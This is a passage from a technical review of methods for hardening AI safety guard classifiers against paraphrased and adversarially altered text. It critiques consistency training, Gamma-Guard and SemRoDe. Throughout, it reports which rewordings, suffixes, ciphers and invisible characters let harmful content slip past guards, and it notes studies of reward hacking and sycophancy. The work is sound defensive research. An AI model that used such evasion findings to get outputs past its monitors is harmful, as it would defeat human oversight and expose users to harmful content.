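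### Flip rates and accuracy

Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. The table shows each model's label flip rates, grouped by the original answer's score. The averages weight the three groups equally. Accuracy comes from a separate test on BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with human safety labels.

| Guard | Unsafe, before | Ambiguous, before | Safe, before | Average, before | Average, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
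|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
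| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

The average flip rate fell by about 58%. Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, and the average relative gain was about 2.5%, or 1.6 percentage points.

The fall in flip rates looks less impressive given the group sizes. The researchers do not give the number of answers in the unsafe group, but it was probably small. Granite Guardian 2B's rate of 35.71% fits 5 flips among 14 answers, and ShieldGemma 2B's 53.12% fits 17 among 32, though multiples of these numbers would also fit. Granite Guardian 8B's rate of 0.06% in the safe group requires at least 1,500 answers. The average may therefore give a few dozen unsafe answers the same weight as well over a thousand safe ones.

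An appendix to the paper divides the answers at 0.5, the verdict threshold. Among answers that the guards originally scored as unsafe, the average share with a paraphrase that passed fell from 68% to 45%. It fell for all six guards, though by only 9 points for Llama Guard 8B. Among answers scored as safe, the share with a paraphrase that the guard flagged rose from 1.6% to 2.6%, with increases for five of the six guards.

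Because safe scores were so common, the total number of flips may have increased. The smallest counts that fit the published rates suggest that between 1% and 4% of answers had unsafe scores (below 0.5). If that share was 2% both before and after training, the share of all answers that flipped would have risen from 2.9% to 3.5%. It would have fallen only if more than about 4% of answers had unsafe scores. Training did make flips from unsafe to safe less common, and these are the flips that help someone get a harmful answer past the guard. But it also made verdicts less stable on answers that the guard considered safe.

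According to *BeaverTails* (2023), a single crowdworker labelled each pair in the version of the dataset that Pinneri and Louizos used, so some of the labels used to measure the accuracy gain are probably wrong. *SAFETY-J* (2024), which tests a safety evaluator on the same benchmark, reports that 1,733 of the 3,021 test pairs (57%) are unsafe. A guard that called every answer unsafe would therefore score 57%, well above ShieldGemma's 48% before training and 49% after it.

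Training seems to have made both guards stricter, based on estimates from their published accuracy and F1 scores. These estimates assume that F1 treats "safe" as the positive class. ShieldGemma 9B flagged about 10% of unsafe answers before training and 14% after it. For Llama Guard 8B, the share of unsafe answers flagged rose from 55% to 61%, and the share of safe answers flagged rose from 4% to 7%.

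That alone would raise accuracy on a test where most answers are unsafe and most errors are misses. Pinneri and Louizos take the gain as evidence that training changed the guards' internal representations. It may have, but requiring a higher safety score before an answer passes might also have improved accuracy, without any training. They did not test this, so the gain does not show that the guards understand paraphrases better.

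### Consistency and calibration

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, for example, about 90% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ bins and averaging the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

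$|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and an ECE of zero is perfect. Pinneri and Louizos found that training for consistency often reduced ECE, even though calibration was not its goal. They compared this training with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides every logit by a constant $T$. If $T$ is greater than 1, all scores move towards 0.5 and the guard becomes less confident. The developer needs labelled examples to choose $T$.

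| Guard | ECE, original | Temperature scaling | Consistency training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| Llama Guard 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 |

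The paper reports an improvement of up to 40%, but the largest fall in ECE from consistency training in this table is 35%, for Llama Guard 1B. The ECE of both Granite Guardian models, which had been the best calibrated, rose by half or more. The results support the claim that the training helped guards that had been badly overconfident, but not the general link between consistency and calibration that Pinneri and Louizos infer. Part of the benefit may again come from the guards becoming stricter. ShieldGemma passed most unsafe answers with high confidence, and flagging more of them would reduce its ECE even if its scores became no more consistent.

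Temperature scaling cannot change a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing a logit by a positive number leaves its sign unchanged. It can only move answers between the three score groups. With $T=5$, for example, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.39, so the answer moves from the unsafe group to the ambiguous one but is still flagged. Such moves made the original guards appear more consistent, lowering their average flip rate over the three groups from 36% to 21% and ShieldGemma 9B's from 29.8% to 1.1%.

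The researchers make this point themselves and confirm that the flip rates at the threshold stay exactly the same. The point still weakens their headline figure, a 58% fall, because consistency training also moves answers between groups. Some of the fall probably comes from that movement, so the rates at the threshold are a better guide to what changed.

A well-calibrated guard can also be unsafe. Of the models ranked in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE but missed more harmful content than any other. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall ECE, at 0.368, but its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on the harmless items that it wrongly flagged. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards but had less reliable confidence estimates than LLaDA-Guard, the model that the paper introduces.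 Developers who use scores to decide which cases need human review need a guard that is both accurate and well calibrated, and should measure accuracy and calibration separately for harmful and harmless texts.

### Unseen styles and user prompts

A guard trained on one model's paraphrases might still fail on other kinds of rewording, so Pinneri and Louizos tested the guards on answers in four styles that were absent from training, including legal jargon and pirate talk. Among confidently unsafe answers, the flip rate fell for every guard, from 85% to 27% for Llama Guard 1B and from 42% to 18% for ShieldGemma 9B.

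But among confidently safe answers, the flip rate rose from 6.47% to 10.04% for Llama Guard 8B, from 13.26% to 17.04% for Llama Guard 1B and from 18.90% to 26.85% for Granite Guardian 8B. It fell for the other three guards. The increases matter because the large majority of answers are safe, and they fit other signs that training made some guards stricter. The test has no ground-truth labels, so some of the new flips may be harmful answers that the guard had previously missed. If most are harmless, the training has made these guards more likely to flag answers for their unusual style.

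All these styles are natural rewordings that nobody selected for their ability to defeat the guard, so the method is closer to augmentation than to adversarial training. An attacker can try many wordings and keep one that works. After training, 45% of the answers that a guard scored as unsafe still had at least one paraphrase that passed, although the paraphrasing model had not been searching for weaknesses. Pinneri and Louizos don't claim that their method protects against attacks, and they suggest combining it with adversarial training.

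The paraphrases are also of the protected model's answers, so the results apply to guards that check output. An attacker writes the prompt and has only indirect control over the wording of the answer. Whether the same training would stabilise a guard that checks prompts is an open question. In preliminary experiments for *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models (models that score answers during the training of a language model), training on paraphrased prompts worked less well than training on paraphrased answers. This hints that guards that check prompts may benefit less.

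### Consistent but wrong

The loss does not measure whether an answer is safe. If the guard scores all five versions of a harmful answer at 0.95, the loss is zero and nothing corrects the mistake. Pinneri and Louizos's method of selecting training examples does not help, because it chooses sets partly by how much their scores vary, and the scores in a uniformly wrong set do not vary.

Errors of this kind are common in other tasks. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, altering each question in up to ten ways. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across the altered versions, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Consistency was still informative, since the odds of an error were about eight times higher when answers varied. The proportions may differ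 for safety verdicts, but the results show that a check for agreement can miss many errors.

Training can also make a stable error worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success, but increased sycophancy, in which it agrees with a user's mistakes. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to suppress behaviour that changes with the wording and reinforce behaviour that is stable. They did not test guards, but a guard that reliably passes some category of harm would be showing stable behaviour.

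*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared four methods on two small language models answering multiple-choice questions with hints. All four made the models follow hints less, whether the hints were right or wrong. A guard could similarly learn to ignore differences in wording that change the meaning, and the faulty paraphrases that the judge lets through would encourage this.

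Human labels can anchor the training. The method in *reWordBench* trains a reward model $R$ on a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a human score $s$, along with a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of the answer:

$$\big(R(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first term keeps the model's score close to the human score, and the second, with weight $\alpha$, makes the model score the paraphrase like the original. A model that gave every answer the same score would achieve the lowest possible loss under label-free training, but the first term penalizes it here.

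Even so, this did not make the reward model better at judging safety. On the benchmark's safety questions, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 11.8 points after standard training and by 3.9 points after training with the new loss. But the new loss also lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 78.9% on the original questions and from 75.3% to 73.1% across all the alterations tested. Simply adding the paraphrases to the training data with their human scores reduced the drop from paraphrasing further, to 2.4 points. The new loss did raise accuracy on altered inputs in the benchmark's other three categories, so accuracy on safety may have fallen because the training data contained no questions specifically about safety.

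Differences between the scores a guard gives to paraphrases can also serve as a warning while the guard is running. *SFCoT* (2026) checks the intermediate reasoning of a language model. When a step's safety score is ambiguous, it rewrites the step in several ways, scores every version, and intervenes if the scores vary too much. This requires no retraining, but each ambiguous step needs several extra rewrites and safety checks. The method also relies on the variation that consistency training is meant to remove, so a guard trained for consistency might give every version the same wrong score and trigger no warning.

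Another option is to set the guard's threshold separately for each prompt, using paraphrases of it. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five guards on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts, and their default thresholds flagged between 5% and 92% of them. His remedy assumes that a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are statistically interchangeable. If so, a harmless prompt has a one-in-ten chance of scoring as more dangerous than nine paraphrases of it, and flagging only the prompts that score this way limits false alarms to 10%. In practice, the method brought the false positive rate to between 11% and 23%, and detection of harmful prompts fell from between 36% and 100% to between 10% and 42%. Four of the five guards caught only 10% to 14% of harmful prompts, no more than the share of harmless prompts they would be expected to flag.

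## Gamma-Guard: adapters that correct disturbed representations

Consistency training constrains a guard's scores but not the hidden states that produce them. Gamma-Guard adds small trainable modules, called adapters, that are meant to correct the hidden states of altered text before they reach the layers that produce the verdict. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Gamma-Guard* that adapters raised Llama Guard 3's accuracy on altered text to about 90% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered text by 8 points. Their mathematical argument for the method does not hold, and their test can't show whether the adapters undo alterations or make the guard treat alterations as a sign of harm.

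### Where altered text diverges from plain text

Lv and colleagues first compared plain and altered texts inside Llama Guard, which has 32 layers. They altered the texts by adding suffixes, replacing words and rewriting sentences. They reduced the hidden states to three dimensions and plotted them. The altered texts were already displaced from the plain ones at the embedding layer, the network's input, and were further away at the last layer.

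The researchers also estimated the guard's verdict at every layer by applying its output head, which normally turns only the last hidden state into a word, to the earlier ones. The probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly the same for plain and altered text up to layer 27 and diverged in the last five layers. On altered text, the guard also spread its attention (the weights that set how much each token draws on the others) more thinly and placed less of it on the key words. Lv and colleagues concluded that a disturbance enters at the embedding layer, grows through the network and finally produces a wrong verdict, so the best place to correct it is near the start.

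The displacement at the embedding layer is weak evidence for this account. A token's embedding depends only on the token, so changing the words of a text changes its embeddings whether or not the change misleads the guard. A comparison with alterations that left the verdict unchanged would be more informative, but Lv and colleagues do not report one.

The finding about the last five layers relies on the logit lens, which can mislead because the output head is trained to read only the final layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in one model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was biased towards some words over others by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. In two other models, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. They reduced these errors by training a small translation step for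 each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also found the lens's top predictions in early layers hard to trust, and according to *PatchLens* (2026), they may omit information that the model relies on. Llama Guard might therefore distinguish altered from plain text well before layer 27, in a form that the output head cannot yet decode.

An experiment on another guard, Qwen3Guard, suggests that its middle layers contain information that can decide its verdict. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions but only 15% of the indirect ones. Karne then computed the average difference between the hidden states of blunt and indirect requests in Qwen3Guard and added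 it to the states of indirect requests at layers 13 to 19 and 22. Without any change to the text, this raised the share flagged from 26% to 100% among requests that the protected model would have answered. A random change of the same size had no effect. Karne did not repeat this intervention on Llama Guard.

### Locating an error by intervention

Activation patching is a stronger test of where an error arises. The researcher copies the hidden states of the plain text at one layer into the network while it processes the altered text, and checks whether the right answer returns. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) used both patching and the logit lens on three general-purpose models, changing names or number formats in 677 maths problems without changing the answers. In all three models, the lens showed that predictions diverged earlier when the change caused an error. In Mistral-7B,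 for example, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average, compared with 11.6 for the other problems.

Restoring the states at a single layer by patching corrected 43 of 60 errors in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. An error may therefore not be repairable at one place even when the point of divergence is visible. Llama Guard 3 belongs to the Llama family, so the Llama-3-8B result offers some support for correcting Llama Guard 3's states at selected layers. But when Han and colleagues retrained layers 3 to 5 of Llama-3-8B, partly to align its states for altered and plain problems, they repaired only 11.3% of the errors. Lv and colleagues report no patching experiment.

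A diagnosis should also check whether the guard recovered the harmful meaning. If it did not, the early layers may need correcting, but if it did and still classified the prompt as safe, retraining the final decision may be enough. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to separate these cases in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They took 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and encoded them in 19 ways, from look-alike letters to ciphers. They trained a probe to detect harm in the guard's hidden states for plain prompts, then applied it unchanged to the encoded ones.

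In Llama Guard 3, an ordinary significance test suggested that the probe could detect harm under 17 of the 19 encodings. Most of these results were spurious, because the harmful and harmless prompts differed in length and the probe could recognise particular prompts from its training. After controls for these and other problems, only 3 encodings remained. The largest apparent result came from a cipher under which the probe detected harm in 77 of 100 prompts and the guard blocked none. The controls ruled it out because the guard's underlying language model could not decode that cipher.

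The clearest remaining result involved invisible characters. Llama Guard 3 passed about 8 of 100 harmful prompts even though its hidden states revealed the harm, and WildGuard did the same for about 7. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the guards could have used this information. They describe the diagnosis in *Gamma-Guard* as qualitative, and its plots have none of these controls.

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found a similar gap in guards that review the actions of AI agents. The guards' hidden states contained a stronger signal of unsafe tool use than their output scores did. Some errors may therefore arise late in a guard's processing, and cleaner embeddings would not necessarily prevent them.

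### Three additions to a frozen guard

Gamma-Guard leaves the guard's original weights unchanged. Its main addition is an adapter after the embedding layer, which changes each token's vector $x$ as follows:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \gamma\,\Delta(x), \qquad \Delta(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

The matrix $W_1$ compresses the 4,096 numbers in $x$ to 512, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $W_2$ expands the result to its original size. The trainable number $\gamma$ sets how much of this correction is added. Training starts with $W_2$ at zero and $\gamma$ close to zero, so the guard's behavior is initially unchanged. The two matrices contain about 4.2 million parameters, or 0.05% of an 8-billion-parameter guard. Lv and colleagues report that the whole system adds under 0.1% more parameters and about 2% more time per verdict.

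The second addition corrects attention in some of the later layers. It computes a mask of numbers between −1 and 1 from the adapter's internal values and adds them to the attention scores before the network converts the scores into weights. The conversion is exponential, so the mask in a single layer can change the ratio between two tokens' weights by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. It can therefore reduce a distracting token's influence but not eliminate it, although corrections in several layers can reinforce one another.

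Lv and colleagues also apply a low-pass filter to the hidden states in the first few layers. They treat each component of these states as a signal that varies along the text. The filter removes rapid changes from one token to the next and keeps slower ones, because they assume that adversarial noise mostly changes rapidly.

Research on language models partially supports this idea. *Language Through a Prism* (2020) found that slow components were best for identifying a document's topic, while fast ones were best for identifying a word's part of speech. In *Spectral Probing* (2022), classifying a text's topic or sentiment also depended mainly on slow components. A safety verdict resembles topic classification in some ways, but it can also depend on a single word. *XSTest* (2023), one of the datasets used to test Gamma-Guard, pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", and a filter could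 blur the difference. It is also unclear whether a long suffix or a rewritten sentence produces mostly fast variation. Lv and colleagues do not state the filter's cut-off or report results without the filter, so its contribution is unknown.

### Why a small correction does not cancel the disturbance

Lv and colleagues argue mathematically that the adapter suppresses noise. Suppose an alteration adds a small disturbance $\epsilon$ to the embedding. After the adapter, the difference between the altered and plain vectors is approximately

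$$(I + \gamma J)\,\epsilon$$

$J$, the Jacobian, describes how $\Delta$ responds to small changes in its input, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The adapter suppresses the disturbance only if this product is much shorter than $\epsilon$. Lv and colleagues claim that the adapter does suppress it, because $\gamma$ is below 1 and the adapter's narrow middle keeps $J$ small.

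A small $\gamma J$ makes $I + \gamma J$ nearly equal to $I$, so the disturbance passes through almost unchanged. If multiplying by $\gamma J$ shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length or less, at least 90% of the disturbance remains. To cancel the disturbance, $\gamma J$ would have to be close to $-I$ in the directions that alterations disturb, which requires a strong correction.

The published derivation also has a sign error. It concludes that $(\gamma J - I)\,\epsilon$ is small, which would require $\gamma J$ to be close to $+I$. The adapter would then double the real disturbance.

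Real alterations do not fit the assumption of a small disturbance either. Replacing a word substitutes one embedding for another, and adding a suffix creates new embeddings without changing the existing ones. Disturbances can be large in deeper layers too. The rotation that David and colleagues measured at mistyped tokens left the length of the hidden state about the same. Together, the angle and the length imply that the disturbance was 73% to 94% as long as the state. The rotation also showed no systematic trend with depth, which does not fit a steadily growing disturbance, at least at the altered token.

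The adapter is also limited because it processes each token separately, before attention has mixed in any context, so it always gives the same token the same correction. In effect, it gives the guard a revised table of embeddings. This could weaken tokens typical of attack suffixes or strengthen words that signal harm, but the adapter can't detect when a harmless-looking word has replaced a harmful one. The rest of the guard must make any corrections that depend on context.

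An adapter could still work, because training might produce a strong correction or some other way to change the verdict. Lv and colleagues do not report the final value of $\gamma$ or whether the hidden states of altered text moved closer to those of plain text.

### Which verdict the adapters learn to copy

The training set contained 600 examples, half of them plain and half altered by suffixes, word substitutions or rewriting. The loss compares the logits of the adapted guard, $\hat{z}$, with those of the original guard, $z$, at the last token:

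$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}\big[\text{softmax}(\hat{z}) \,\|\, \text{softmax}(z)\big] + \lambda\gamma^2$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The second term, with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, discourages a large $\gamma$. For plain text, the aim is for the adapted guard to keep its original verdict.

For altered text, the result depends on which input produced $z$, which Lv and colleagues do not specify. Suppose the original guard gives a harmful text a 97% probability of being unsafe and gives its altered version 5%. If $z$ comes from the altered version, the target is the mistaken 5%. The adapted guard starts with almost the same output, so the divergence is already close to zero and training has almost nothing to correct.

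If $z$ comes from the plain version, the target is 97%, the divergence starts at about 3.1, and training pushes the two verdicts together. The reported gains make sense only under this interpretation or with another source of correct targets. Training this way would require pairing each altered text with its original, and the adapted guard would learn any mistakes the original guard made on plain text, as in the consistency training of Pinneri and Louizos.

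Gamma-Guard changes internal states, but in either case the loss compares only outputs. Unlike in representation alignment, no term penalizes differences between the hidden states of altered and plain text.

### Accuracy on Llama Guard

Lv and colleagues tested 12 attacks on BeaverTails, XSTest and AdvBench (a collection of harmful requests), with 100 examples per attack on each dataset. Two of the attacks add phrases or suffixes, seven replace words, and three rewrite phrases or whole sentences. The table gives accuracy for Llama Guard 3 8B, averaged over the 12 attacks. STShield is a jailbreak detector for chat models that the researchers adapted for comparison.

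| Dataset | Altered, original guard | Altered, STShield | Altered, Gamma-Guard | Plain, original guard | Plain, STShield | Plain, Gamma-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2.8% | 72.2% | 94.2% | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2.0% | 69.6% | 92.3% | 100% | 95% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22.2% | 69.1% | 86.8% | 100% | 93% | 92% |

Lv and colleagues write that the unmodified guards' accuracy is 3% or less, but their detailed results show 22% for Llama Guard 3 on AdvBench. Gamma-Guard's gain there is about 65 points, compared with the 90 they claim overall. Their summary also assigns two of Llama Guard 2's averages to the wrong datasets. The correct averages with Gamma-Guard are 95.1% on BeaverTails, 84.4% on XSTest and 77.8% on AdvBench.

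The original guard scored perfectly on plain text because of how the researchers chose the labels. They relied on a label when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check all agreed, so Llama Guard 3 could hardly be wrong. The fall to 92% means the adapters changed about 8% of the guard's verdicts on these texts. Their effect on disputed texts, where a guard is more likely to err, is unknown.

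On AdvBench, Gamma-Guard was least accurate against two sentence-rewriting attacks, scoring 73% and 66%. Lv and colleagues regard such rewriting as the method's main weakness, but accuracy under the same two attacks was 96% and 92% on BeaverTails and about 90% on XSTest. With Llama Guard 2 on AdvBench, these attacks were among the easier ones.

### How often to correct attention

Lv and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes or varies parts of a system, to compare how often attention is corrected. An interval of 5 means a correction in every fifth layer. They used five attacks on BeaverTails and kept the embedding adapter throughout. The following figures are averages of their results.

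| Attention correction | Accuracy on altered text | Accuracy on plain text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 94% |
| Every layer | 96.4% | 90% |
| Every 5 layers | 96.8% | 92% |
| Every 10 layers | 91.6% | 90% |
| Every 15 layers | 92.4% | 90% |

The original guard averaged 6.4% on the same attacks in the main experiment, so the embedding adapter appears to account for much of the gain. Attention correction adds at least 25 points, even with an interval of 15, which affects only two or three layers. This further gain is consistent with the limits of the embedding adapter, which has no access to context.

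Lv and colleagues recommend an interval of 5 as the best balance between robustness and clean accuracy, but the differences between the intervals may be noise. All 30 published values in this ablation are even numbers, which suggests 50 examples per value. With so few examples, an accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The results also don't exactly match the main results for any version. For example, the version with an interval of 5 scored 96% on one word-substitution attack, compared with 90% in the main experiment.

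### Familiar attacks and missing false alarm rates

Lv and colleagues call two of their attacks character-level, but neither changes spelling. One is a gradient-based search for a suffix. The other comes from *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, 2024), which added short phrases to a text to inflate the score a language model gave it. The remaining attacks replace or rewrite words and sentences. High accuracy on these attacks is therefore no evidence that Gamma-Guard withstands the typos and look-alike letters that Baszta was built for.

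Lv and colleagues trained the adapters on 600 examples from the same three datasets they used for testing, and these examples covered the same broad types of attack as the tests. The researchers do not confirm that the test texts were absent from training. The results may therefore measure only how well the adapters handle alterations like those in their training data.

Lv and colleagues also do not specify whether they ran the attacks again on the adapted guard or reused altered texts that had defeated the original one. This matters because detection can depend heavily on which model an attack targets. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested an unmodified Llama Guard 3 on 50 harmful prompts with optimised suffixes. The guard detected all 50 when the suffixes targeted only the chat model, but only one when they also targeted the guard.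 If Lv and colleagues reused the altered texts, part of Gamma-Guard's success may be due to the attacks having been aimed at the original guard.

The largest omission is that Lv and colleagues don't report results separately for harmless altered text. They give only overall accuracy, with no false positive rate for either plain or altered text. They had suitable data, since XSTest contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts and BeaverTails also has both kinds. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on it.

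Gamma-Guard missed 8% of the plain AdvBench requests, so it does not flag everything, but it caught 100% of the requests with added phrases or suffixes. If the adapters merely cancelled the additions, the guard should have caught about the same share of both. Its higher rate on altered requests suggests that it may treat the additions themselves as a sign of harm. If so, it would probably flag some harmless prompts with similar additions, as the Granite Guardian models did with look-alike symbols.

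Karne's experiments show how training can produce this kind of shortcut and how to reduce it. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on ordinary harmless prompts and on indirect, direct and blunt versions of harmful requests. In tests on new harmful requests that the protected model would have answered, the share of indirect ones the guard caught rose from 24% to 98%. But the share of indirectly worded harmless prompts it flagged also rose, from 0.6% to 16.1%. When Karne rewrote the harmless training prompts at the same three levels of directness, this rate fell to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests. Gamma-Guard's developers could check for a similar problem by applying their 12 attacks to harmless prompts and reporting how many the guard flags.

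### Aligning features directly: SemRoDe

An earlier method, SemRoDe, includes the comparison of internal states that Gamma-Guard's loss lacks. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, which they trained to classify film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic. They found that replacing words moved texts to a separate region of the classifier's feature space, the space of vectors from which it computes its answer. The part that computes the answer had learned only from unaltered texts and often failed in this region.

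SemRoDe uses an existing attack to alter a tenth of the training texts and then adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\text{MMD}(H, H')$$

The first term rewards correct answers on plain texts. The second, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how much a batch of plain feature vectors, $H$, differs from a batch of altered ones, $H'$. It transforms the vectors before comparing the two averages, so it also captures differences in the groups' spread and shape. Training therefore brings the two groups together without matching each altered text to its original.

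The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews. All the defences were trained on alterations from one attack, TextFooler, so the other three attacks were new to them.

| Training | Plain text | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 13.8% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| Altered texts added to the data | 85.6% | 11.8% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 4.0% |
| Alignment by L2 distance | 85.4% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 26.6% | 2.4% |
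| Alignment by MMD | 85.8% | 39.0% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 28.6% |

Adding altered texts to BERT's training data did not help, but aligning the features with MMD improved accuracy under all four attacks and barely reduced it on plain text. RoBERTa benefited more. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12.0% to 21.4% with the added texts and to 54.8% with MMD. BERT did worse with L2 distance, the straight-line distance between vectors, than with no defence, so a developer aligning a guard's hidden states can't assume that any measure of similarity will work.

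This is better evidence of generalisation than the test of Gamma-Guard, because it includes attacks absent from training. The attacks also searched for weaknesses in each defended classifier, which helps to explain why the accuracies are much lower. Even with MMD, TextFooler defeated BERT on 55% of the reviews BERT had classified correctly. All four attacks replace words, so the results do not extend to added suffixes or rewritten sentences.

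Training with SemRoDe, including the time to create the altered texts, took about 3.4 times as much computation as ordinary training. FreeLB++, a method that disturbs embeddings directly, took nearly 13 times as much.

Applying SemRoDe to a guard could also bring altered harmful texts closer to plain harmless ones, because MMD compares all plain texts with all altered ones, regardless of their labels. Formento and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest taking the classes into account, which for a guard would mean comparing harmful texts only with harmful ones. They also did not create new altered texts during training.

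## Training against a generator that keeps adapting

SemRoDe's altered texts stay fixed while the classifier changes during training. Once a guard classifies most of a fixed set correctly, the set exposes few of the guard's remaining errors. Online adversarial training uses a generator, a language model that writes new texts and adapts to the current guard's mistakes. The generator carries out the inner search of the adversarial objective, and the outer step trains the guard on the resulting texts.

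Apple researchers trained a very small guard this way, but the rounds that rewarded the generator for the guard's errors lowered the guard's scores. DARWIN-Guard, a larger guard trained in 20 short rounds, catches more harmful prompts than the guard it started from. The main difference is how each team handled rewritten texts whose meaning had changed.

### A guard with 300 million parameters

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, built a guard that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Its base model, Lite-Oute-1-300M-Instruct, is about 4% of the size of Llama Guard 3 8B. Mistral-7B did slightly worse in an initial comparison on the same data, so the researchers kept the smaller model.

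They first enlarged the training data without any adaptation. Experts wrote example queries for each risk category, including borderline cases. Language models then expanded these into related concepts, placed the concepts in realistic queries and varied the style. Other models paraphrased queries from public datasets, for instance by changing the tense or substituting synonyms. The resulting 1 million queries were half safe and half unsafe, and 200,000 of them were paraphrases. Each paraphrase was an ordinary labeled training example, whereas Pinneri and Louizos had used paraphrases to make a guard's scores agree.

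Some of these labels may be wrong. One instruction tells the model to replace some words with offensive words that sound the same, which could make a harmless query offensive. The guard could also learn an unintended cue, because models with safety restrictions wrote the safe queries and models without them wrote the unsafe ones.

The table shows results on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and on WildGuard's test set. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a classifier's scores separate harmful from harmless prompts across all thresholds, while F1 depends on one threshold.

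| Training data | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPR | WildGuard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.492 | 0.442 | 0.829 |
| With 100,000 synthetic queries | 0.589 | 0.666 | 0.776 |
| With 1 million synthetic queries | 0.554 | 0.565 | 0.855 |
| Original data, cleaned | 0.589 | 0.434 | 0.867 |
| Three datasets combined, cleaned | 0.686 | 0.737 | 0.818 |
| Then texts from a fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 | 0.848 |
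| Then one round with a reward | 0.566 | 0.776 | not given |
| Then a second round with a reward | 0.470 | 0.694 | not given |

Augmentation alone had a limited effect on ToxicChat. The first 100,000 queries raised F1 by about 10 points, but using ten times as many lost some of that gain and left the guard well below the best earlier result, 0.669. Cleaning the original data raised F1 just as much without adding any text. Ilin and colleagues cleaned it by adding a loss term that clusters the examples by how hard they are to fit, then removing the hardest cluster as probable labelling errors.

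Filtering the synthetic data helped even more. Keeping only queries whose embeddings resembled those of real ToxicChat examples raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 and AUPR from 0.56 to 0.79. Some of this gain probably comes from fitting the training data to one benchmark. Still, the filtered data produced the paper's best ToxicChat result without an adapting generator.

### Rewarding the generator for the guard's errors

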